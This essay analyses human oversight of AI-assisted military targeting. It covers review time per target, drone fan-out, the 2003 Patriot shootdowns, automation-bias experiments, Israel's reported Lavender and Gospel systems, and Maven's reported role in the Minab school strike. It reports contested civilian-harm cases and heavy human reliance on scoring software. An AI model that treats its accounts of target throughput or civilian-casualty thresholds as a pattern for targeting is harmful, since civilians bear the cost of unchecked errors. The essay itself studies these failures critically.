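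This is an illustration, because published accounts of recent campaigns do not give the number of reviewers. Keeping twenty desks occupied day and night would take at least forty people on twelve-hour shifts. Several people may check the same target. If three people check each of the 1,000 targets in turn, each person has less than ten minutes per target, although together they spend 29 minutes on it.

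Targets also arrive unevenly. If 500 of the 1,000 came within four hours, the twenty reviewers would have less than ten minutes for each of those, even though the day's average would still be 29 minutes. Staff may, however, have studied many of the targets before the war. If they had already examined 800 of the 1,000 and needed only five minutes to check each of those for changes, they would have more than two hours for each of the 200 new ones. But the shorter checks would be safe only if five minutes were enough to notice, for instance, that a military building had become a school.

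The 2026 US campaign against Iran began at roughly the pace of the 1,000-target example. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in that time. These claims differ because officers could have rejected some generated targets and struck others that the software had not generated. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day from Manson's book on Project Maven.

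The pace slowed after the first day. The Arms Control Association reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Pigman cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. At 340 a day, the same twenty reviewers would have almost an hour and a half for each target.

Israel attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. This total comes from Israeli military figures reported in the Guardian's *'The Gospel'* (Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh, 2023), which compares it with the 2014 war, when Israel struck between 5,000 and 6,000 targets in 51 days. The daily rate in 2023 was about four times as high as in 2014.

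With twenty reviewers, the Israeli rate would allow 67 minutes for each target. Yet officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking some of the men whom Israel's Lavender software had marked for attack. The actual number of reviewers may have been much smaller, and the software marked many people whom Israel did not attack. Even so, the contrast shows that the formula gives only an upper limit on review time, since a commander can order quick checks even when there is time for longer ones, and a reviewer who trusts the list may not use the time available.

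These totals don't measure how much judgement went into each target. They leave out how many targets reviewers refused, how many they had examined before the war and how often one target needed several attacks. The unit also varies, since Kane and Chaudhry describe the Iran total as 13,000 strikes and the White House describes it as 13,000 targets. Some Iranian targets were probably easier to review than others. The White House listed about 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 in industry, and a radar site in open country may take less time to check than a workshop in a city.

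Software can also supply new targets once people have reviewed the existing ones. The Arms Control Association describes a version of Maven that can examine damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. Reviewers who finish one list quickly may simply get the next one sooner.

### One person and many drones

A person supervising several machines has to divide their attention between them. Engineers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). In its common form, the estimate is:

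Fan-out = time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for four minutes before it needs attention, and each interaction takes 30 seconds. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can attend to eight others, so the fan-out is nine. If each interaction is a two-minute check of a possible target, the fan-out drops to three. An army could raise it back to nine by cutting the check to 30 seconds, but the operator would lose three-quarters of the time for judging each target.

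The basic estimate assumes that the operator notices each request and turns to it at once. Cummings and Paul Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), added the time that drones spend waiting. A drone may wait while the operator deals with others, while the operator works out what it has been doing, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They added this delay to the interaction time:

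Fan-out = time left alone ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting for each 30-second interaction, the fan-out in the first example drops from nine to five. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, adding waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent with a highly automated system that needed an operator's help only when something unusual happened.

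These are averages, and in combat many drones may need attention at once. Nine drones might find possible targets at the same moment, each set to attack after 60 seconds unless the operator vetoes it. An operator who needs 30 seconds for each check could examine two targets in that time, and the other seven drones would attack unchecked. If the drones had to wait for approval instead, those seven would keep circling, and some targets might escape.

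Tests show that one person can direct far more than nine machines without having to attend to each one. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker describe such a test in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2025). At a US military training site in 2021, one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 aerial and ground robots, giving many of the orders to groups. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

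This is impressive evidence about commanding a swarm, but much weaker evidence about controlling attacks, because the robots fired no real weapons. A commander who sends 40 robots to surround a building makes one decision, but would have to make 40 more if each robot then found a different person inside and needed permission to attack.

Swarms in combat have been much smaller. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, in *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, that Ukrainian soldiers using Swarmer's software typically sent out three drones together. The mission needed three people instead of nine, which still left one person for every drone.

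A high fan-out can therefore mean either that a good display helps an operator understand each drone faster, which leaves more time to judge its targets, or that the drones need less of the operator's attention. A landmine, for example, can be left alone for years, so its user's fan-out is almost unlimited.

### Where the saved time goes

The best argument for faster software is that it can leave more time for judgement before a fixed deadline. Suppose staff find a missile launcher that will probably move in 30 minutes. If they need 25 minutes to collect the pictures, check the no-strike list and find a suitable weapon, the commander has five minutes to decide. If software does the preparation in one minute, the commander has 29. Crowe made a similar point in 1988 about Aegis, whose long-range radar normally gives a crew more time for "considered judgments", but the Vincennes was too close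 to the airfield to benefit much.

The Agent Network, a US tool announced in June 2026, takes this approach further. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon), the tool uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says the tool does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

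The options appear in "seconds", but a commander could still spend an hour on them. However, the announcement sets no minimum review time, and the main benefit it presents is a shorter time between identifying a development and acting on it. A tool that scans continuously can also supply more options before anyone has finished with the earlier ones.

People may have to supervise the agents too. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence official who does not work on the programme said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. If a commander doubts an option, someone has to find out which agents produced it and from what data, which may take much longer than the few seconds it took to generate.

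In remarks reported by Breaking Defense in *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argued that speed and care can go together. People and machines both make mistakes, he said, and each can catch the other's. The combined-accuracy rule for two independent observers makes this plausible, but the human check only helps if people have time to make it. The usage figures that the Pentagon released do not show whether people had that time, because the figures measure how much work the software did, not how long people spent checking it. Classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, and at one point users processed about 20 billion tokens (the small units of text that language models handle) a day.

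An army can use the time that software saves in several ways. Suppose preparing a target takes 50 minutes of staff work and judging it takes ten, and software cuts the preparation to five. The same staff could then spend 55 minutes judging each target, or keep the ten-minute judgement and handle four times as many. Commanders could also keep the number of targets the same and cut three-quarters of the staff. If 2 per cent of approvals are wrong at both volumes, approving 400 targets instead of 100 raises mistaken attacks from two to eight.

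The available evidence suggests that the time AI saves mostly goes towards handling more targets and reducing staff. Kane and Chaudhry report that the opening of the Iran campaign had more than twice the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion. In exercises with Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps used the saving to run a much smaller targeting cell. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, now see a chance to shorten the 72-hour cycle in which the US military plans its daily air missions. They say that AI could make such work faster and less labour-intensive while maintaining human judgement, which is a more modest aim than using the saved time for more judgement.

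This evidence is incomplete, because nobody has published review times from before and after Maven arrived. American reviewers may have gained several minutes per target even as the number of targets rose. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) treats speed and scale as a possible humanitarian benefit as well as a risk, and warns against assuming that a "support" system actually helps its users. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 were more worried, and said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

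Commanders also choose many of the deadlines that leave reviewers short of time. A missile launcher may move, and there are good military reasons to hit air defences all at once, before the enemy can respond. But a factory will still be there the next day, so if reviewers have six minutes to assess one, it is usually because somebody decided how many targets the force should strike that day.

A commander could instead fix the review time and let it limit the number of targets. If each target needed 30 minutes of attention, twenty reviewers working round the clock could handle at most 960 a day. To strike 5,000 a day, a force would need 105 reviewers on duty at all times, and more than 200 people to fill the shifts.

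## Operator training, experience and trust

Thirty minutes of review time helps only a reviewer who knows what to look for. An experienced analyst might spend it comparing a building with older pictures of it, while a newcomer might reread the software's summary. Both have the same software, automation level, authority and time, but the experienced analyst has much more human agency.

Operators need to know the task, such as how to tell a fighter from an airliner. They also need to know which objects the system confuses, in what conditions and how often. And they need practice in overriding it when it is wrong, so that they know what each control does in each mode. People often have one of these without the others. A veteran radar operator may never have seen new software make a mistake, and an engineer who knows the software's faults may be unable to recognise a fighter.

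### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire missiles at threats. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but can only veto shots in automatic mode.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came to trust the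 mode, and then reduced its crews' experience and training.

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for this label covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

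The Patriot crew were fully qualified and followed the rules for self-defence. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, but not the specific threats from Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. They also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a nearby battery, and they lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

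Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the Patriot battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt, according to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents.

By the time of the third accident, about a week later, commanders had added a safeguard. Batteries kept Patriot in automatic mode but left their launchers on standby, so someone could check again before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired at once. Its missile searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy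 F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

Making the launchers ready had the same effect as turning the key on an Aegis ship, but the director did not realise that it amounted to approval. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the recommendation was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Crew or software?

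Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of them against friendly aircraft. He blames the Army for trusting the system naively and for failing to see that supervising automation is a different job from operating a weapon by hand. Crews had qualified by performing rote drills correctly. Hawley calls such crews "brittle", a word engineers use for software that fails in unusual cases. He concludes that any automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

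The automation level can hide this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong identification.

The crews' knowledge of the task had also suffered. For 12 years, Patriot officers had trained mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air "have atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

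Ding argues that explanations based on training leave out the people who built the system. Patriot's trouble with IFF had already appeared in exercises, and pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars often locked on to them. The contractor had consulted operators too late in the software's development to change the basic design. Hawley makes the same complaint about how the military develops systems, so the two differ mostly in emphasis. That difference still affects the remedy, because better training might have helped a crew doubt a false label, while engineers could have made false labels less common.

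A Defense Science Board task force concluded that Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. But the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado already decided whether to fire, and their training had given them little reason to question what the screen showed, so a greater role would not have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

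### How the Navy prepared Aegis crews

Aegis has almost the same range of modes as Patriot, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that the Navy prepared its crews very differently. 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic setting. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that "it is quite possible that the IFF equipment may be functioning improperly" and told crews to get as many air units as possible to investigate a contact that did not answer.

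An Aegis crew with this training knew about, and could check for, a failure that the crew that shot down the Tornado had not learned to suspect. The Aegis crew therefore had more agency at the same level of automation. But the manual also required the crew to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come. A crew that followed this rule might also have fired on the silent Tornado.

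The Navy's approach has also failed in another way, when the crew of the Vincennes disregarded correct data from Aegis. Teaching people to be sceptical of a machine does not by itself teach them when it is right. The comparison rests on only a few accidents, and the Patriot crews were mainly guarding against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for checking than most aircraft do.

### Does knowing about AI help?

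Experiments suggest that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

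The researchers also scored each person's background in AI on knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with some background and fell to 16 per cent at the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

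If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could increase their trust in it without teaching them when to doubt it. But the evidence is weaker than the large sample suggests. The curve includes people who rightly changed a wrong answer, so it measures reliance rather than automation bias. Only 25 participants answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly. Participants also did little better than guessing on the practice task, averaging 2.65 of five pictures right when chance would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to accept help.

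In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army educates future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
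|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadets also based their trust on evidence, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public sample.

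The last row of the table probably overstates how often both groups rejected good advice. The paper describes the trials in that row as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it counts 1,592 of them. That is close to the expected total for all easier trials with AI advice, since 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four out of nine, would produce about 1,560. The count therefore appears to include people whose first answer was right and whose advice agreed with it, so they had nothing to change.

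The study does not show that military training made the cadets more careful. West Point selects its students, so they may already have differed from the public before any training. They also took the test three years after the public, in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar, and they were much better at recognising the aircraft. Neither practice scores nor background in AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice in the adjusted analysis, so something else about the cadets may explain the difference. The results may also not apply to serving operators, because the cadets were volunteers taking a short survey for a little course credit, and no lives depended on their answers.

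### Advice about whether to kill

People deferred much more in an experiment where they had to rely on memory. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

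When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent of the time online. In 61.9 per cent of laboratory cases and 66.7 per cent of online cases, they reversed the decision to kill or spare that their first answer implied. In the laboratory, 72.1 per cent of first answers were right, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

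The researchers did not intend the task to resemble real targeting, and they recommend testing people with military or police experience. Like many targeting staff, participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they had no good way to discover that the robot was guessing.

In the aircraft test, members of the public followed wrong advice in only about 18 per cent of the trials where they received it. The two rates are not fully comparable, because some of that advice probably matched a participant's own mistake. Participants in the aircraft test could also compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook and colleagues gave their participants no such reference. In the Holbrook study, participants who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it (66 per cent on average) than those who changed it (49 per cent).

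Trust may also depend on what the advice is about. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none said they had followed its advice blindly. An officer might therefore reject a machine's advice on whether an attack is justified but accept its identification of the man in the picture as a fighter.

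### When the machine is nearly always right

Operators may miss more of a machine's errors as the machine gets better. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. One likely reason is that checking a very accurate system rarely turns up an error. Someone who reviews 50 recommendations a day from software that is wrong once in 1,000 will meet an error about once every 20 days.

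The more accurate system may still be safer overall. Suppose software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its operator catches 70 per cent of the errors, so 3 per cent of cases end in a mistake. A new version is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, and the operator, now less watchful, catches 20 per cent of the errors, so 0.8 per cent of cases end in a mistake. But if the unit moves to an unfamiliar city, where the new software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the operator still catches only 20 per cent of the errors, 8 per cent of cases end in a mistake.

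Something similar may have happened with Patriot. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but no accidents, and says the Army's pride in the system turned into complacency. In 2003, Patriot again operated in crowded skies, this time with less experienced crews.

Telling operators to pay attention does not solve the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and asked how to make crews vigilant at the right time. Hawley considers it unrealistic to demand vigilance for so long. When something unusual does happen, the operator first has to work out what the system has been doing, which leaves less time to respond.

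Operators need much longer to rebuild a faded skill than to regain their attention when an alarm sounds. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita discuss the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. A flurry of warnings made it hard for the pilots to understand what was happening. The accident also raised concern that automation was eroding pilots' skills by giving them fewer chances to fly in difficult conditions.

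Operators may also learn a machine's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. Occasional exercises without the software may therefore not be enough to restore an operator's judgement, because the operator also needs to find out which answers were right.

### What training can repair

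Training could have given the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado a reason to hesitate. If they had known that Patriot could mistake a returning aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and that a friendly aircraft's IFF could fail, they might have waited to see whether its flight path changed. Using this knowledge would have taken no extra time, but waiting would have been dangerous because a real missile could have destroyed their radar and killed them. Training can help a crew estimate the odds more accurately, but the choice remains risky.

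After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It taught crews to question the system's classifications and added situations like those in the war to their training. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that operators still changed jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes kept happening in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. The crews may have learned to recognise the accidents of 2003 but not to deal with a new kind of failure.

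Hawley recommends hands-on training with difficult cases that make operators work out when to trust the system. Examiners could also vary the machine's performance. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes Joint Activity Testing, which measures how well people perform with strong, mediocre and poor AI. Such tests have found that even experts often struggle to recognise an AI's mistakes and recover from them. They could show whether reviewers in a targeting cell notice when software that worked well last month has started to fail.

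Armies also have to decide whom to train and where to assign them. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, wrote for the Modern War Institute that machines are rarely paired with someone expert enough to audit their output, and that inexperienced leaders may defer more to machines. The AutoPractices Project recommends continuous training for developers, testers and policymakers as well as operators. Training this wider group could help with faults that a crew cannot correct, such as Patriot's overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles.

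More training for the crew could not have supplied the missing IFF codes or repaired the Tornado's power supply. An expert who sees only a false missile track and has seconds to respond may do no better than a novice. In such cases a commander has to provide another source of information, allow more time or restrict what the system may attack.

After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the system needed to stop.

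## Orders, staffing and data set before the operator sees a target

The Air Force's order took Patriot out of the war without changing its crews, its software or its automation level. Other decisions made far from the operator can matter just as much. Commanders decide how many targets they want and how many civilian deaths they will accept. Planners and developers decide what confidence level the software must reach before it marks somebody and which records it uses. Officials decide how many people will check the result.

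People make all of these decisions, so agency that an operator loses may have moved to someone more senior rather than to a machine.

### How a cutoff makes a list

Software that scores people produces a list of targets only once somebody chooses a cutoff. Suppose it scores the 100,000 adults of a town, 3,000 of whom are fighters. Fighters tend to score higher than other people, but the two groups' scores overlap.

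| Cutoff | Fighters on the list | Others on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,500 | 194 | 11% |
| Loose | 2,400 | 1,940 | 45% |

The software distinguishes fighters from non-fighters equally well under both cutoffs, with a d′ of about 2.9. Lowering the cutoff adds 2,646 people to the list, and about two-thirds of them are not fighters. A commander who demands more targets gets them from this part of the ranking, where the evidence is weakest. Anyone who checked a sample under the strict cutoff would badly underestimate the errors under the loose one.

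### What the Gospel and Lavender reportedly produced

Israel reportedly used several linked systems in Gaza. One of them, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), nominates buildings and other structures as targets. The Conversation cites an earlier report that the system generates targets "almost automatically". The Israeli military, quoted by the Guardian in 2023, said the Gospel gives a recommendation to a human researcher, with the goal of a complete match between the recommendation and the researcher's own identification. A complete match could mean that both are accurate, or that the researcher has stopped disagreeing with the system.

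Most of what the public knows about Lavender, a system that marks people, comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call. *‘Lavender’* relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Fortune (2024), Longreads (2024) and Progressive Hub relayed the story, but they don't confirm it independently because they drew on the same six officers.

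According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers had trained it on data about known members. One source objected that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers. Software trained on such examples will tend to give high scores to other civil defence workers.

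The army then set the cutoff, and changed it during the war. When it defined an operative broadly, the list included police and civil defence staff. At its longest, the list had as many as 37,000 people. Sources also described constant pressure from superiors to supply more targets.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to find out why the software had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target to make sure he was male.

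According to an officer quoted by Common Dreams, whom Abraham calls B., officers at first checked for errors by the machine but later confirmed only that the target was a man. A person still approved each target throughout, but Bode's repeated mapping could reveal this kind of drift.

A third system, "Where's Daddy?", followed people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families. Officers then compared the expected civilian deaths with a limit. Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and that it sometimes allowed more than 100 for a senior commander.

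A limit like that is only as reliable as the estimate officers compare with it. According to Abraham, software estimated how many people were in a house from the number who had lived there before the war and the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If the army thought half had left, a house that usually held ten people counted as holding five. But if two other families had taken shelter there, it might hold twenty, and nobody would find out unless they checked that house.

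### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejects this account of the human role. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military maintains that the computer-driven data is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, the military also denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

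The disagreement over what to call the system is partly about words, since a database that combines sources and ranks people would fit both descriptions. The disagreement about checks is factual, with the military citing its directives and the six officers describing what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers did not follow the directives, in which case the practice's place on the spectrum would depend on what the officers did. Without the logs of individual approvals, outsiders cannot tell how common the 20-second checks were.

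The reported error rate of 10 per cent would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there wrongly, but the army did not attack everyone it marked. The rate also came from a sample that tested Lavender under one cutoff, and it may not hold for the others the army later used.

### Why the cutoff mattered more than the 20 seconds

A longer check of the same kind would have achieved little, although the 20 seconds drew the most attention. In the town with the loose cutoff, 1,940 people are wrongly on the list. If one in twenty of them is a woman, checking each target's sex removes 97 people, whether it takes 20 seconds or ten minutes. Returning to the strict cutoff removes 1,746 of them. More time helps only if officers use it to look at evidence that could show a man is not a fighter, and the reported rules did not require them to do that.

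Whoever set Lavender's cutoff may have had much more human agency than the officers who approved names. That person could know the sample's error rate, take days to decide and change the cutoff at will, which would meet all three parts of the AutoPractices definition for the policy as a whole.

But that person did not judge the individual men. The cutoff determined how long the list was, and the software's scores determined who was on it. If the scores had been different, different men would have died, even if everyone in the army had behaved the same way. By that test the machine had a great deal of agency, even though people had made every rule. Some human agency had moved from the approving officers to their superiors, but people had largely stopped judging whether a particular man was a fighter.

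Rules made in advance preserve more human agency when few innocent people or objects can fit them. The captain of an Aegis ship decides in advance which kinds of object the ship may fire at, without knowing which ones will appear, but hardly any civilian object resembles a cruise missile. Rules that identify fighters by their phone records and contacts preserve less human agency, because a great many civilians have similar records and contacts.

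Reducing the number of human decisions may also have been part of the plan. Abraham discusses a 2021 book, published in English under a pen name, whose writer +972 identified as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200. The book describes people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

### An old record in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The local prosecutor gave the lower figure, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The higher figure adds the 168 children and 14 teachers counted by Iranian state media, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school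 strike, report reveals* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children.

Satellite images from 2013 show the school in the same compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and the school had its own entrance. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the school as part of the base, and Central Command took its coordinates from that database.

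Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that an American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also describes an analyst's note that was missed and systems that did not exchange data. Without intending to, the people who kept those systems separate had decided that a targeting officer in 2026 would not see the note.

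There may have been a later chance to catch the mistake. Three unnamed sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If so, people disregarded correct output from a machine, as the crew of the Vincennes did in 1988. An analyst who saw such a warning but had orders to proceed would have known about the problem without having the power to act on it.

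### Fewer people to check

According to Bloomberg's sources, no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike. Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one. Across the department, cuts of about 90 per cent had left fewer than 20 people doing it.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's main centre for the subject, went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon document cited in Turse (2026), *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Before the cuts, the centre had trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies. It later scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant may help the remaining staff write assessments faster, but not for major incidents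 such as Minab, which, officials told Turse, the staff are not allowed to investigate.

A specialist who looked at the site would probably have found the school. Satellite pictures from 2018 show a football pitch and playground markings, and Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. It is less certain that even a full team would have looked, because ten people could not have studied more than 1,000 targets closely in a few days. They would have had to choose which to examine, and a building that had an old record and stood beside a base ought to have been high on their list.

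### Human error and fast software

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was more likely than new technology to have caused the strike. Unnamed sources, including former military officials, told Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. They said people would also have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare far more images and public records than human analysts can.

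Bloomberg's later reporting gives the software a larger role. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that the site was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some of them expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do here. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, but the article describes three causes: old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI.

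These accounts can be reconciled. People created the error by failing to update the database, and other people assumed that the software would catch it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider part of the system's job, they did not meet the first part of the AutoPractices definition, which is understanding the system's functions.

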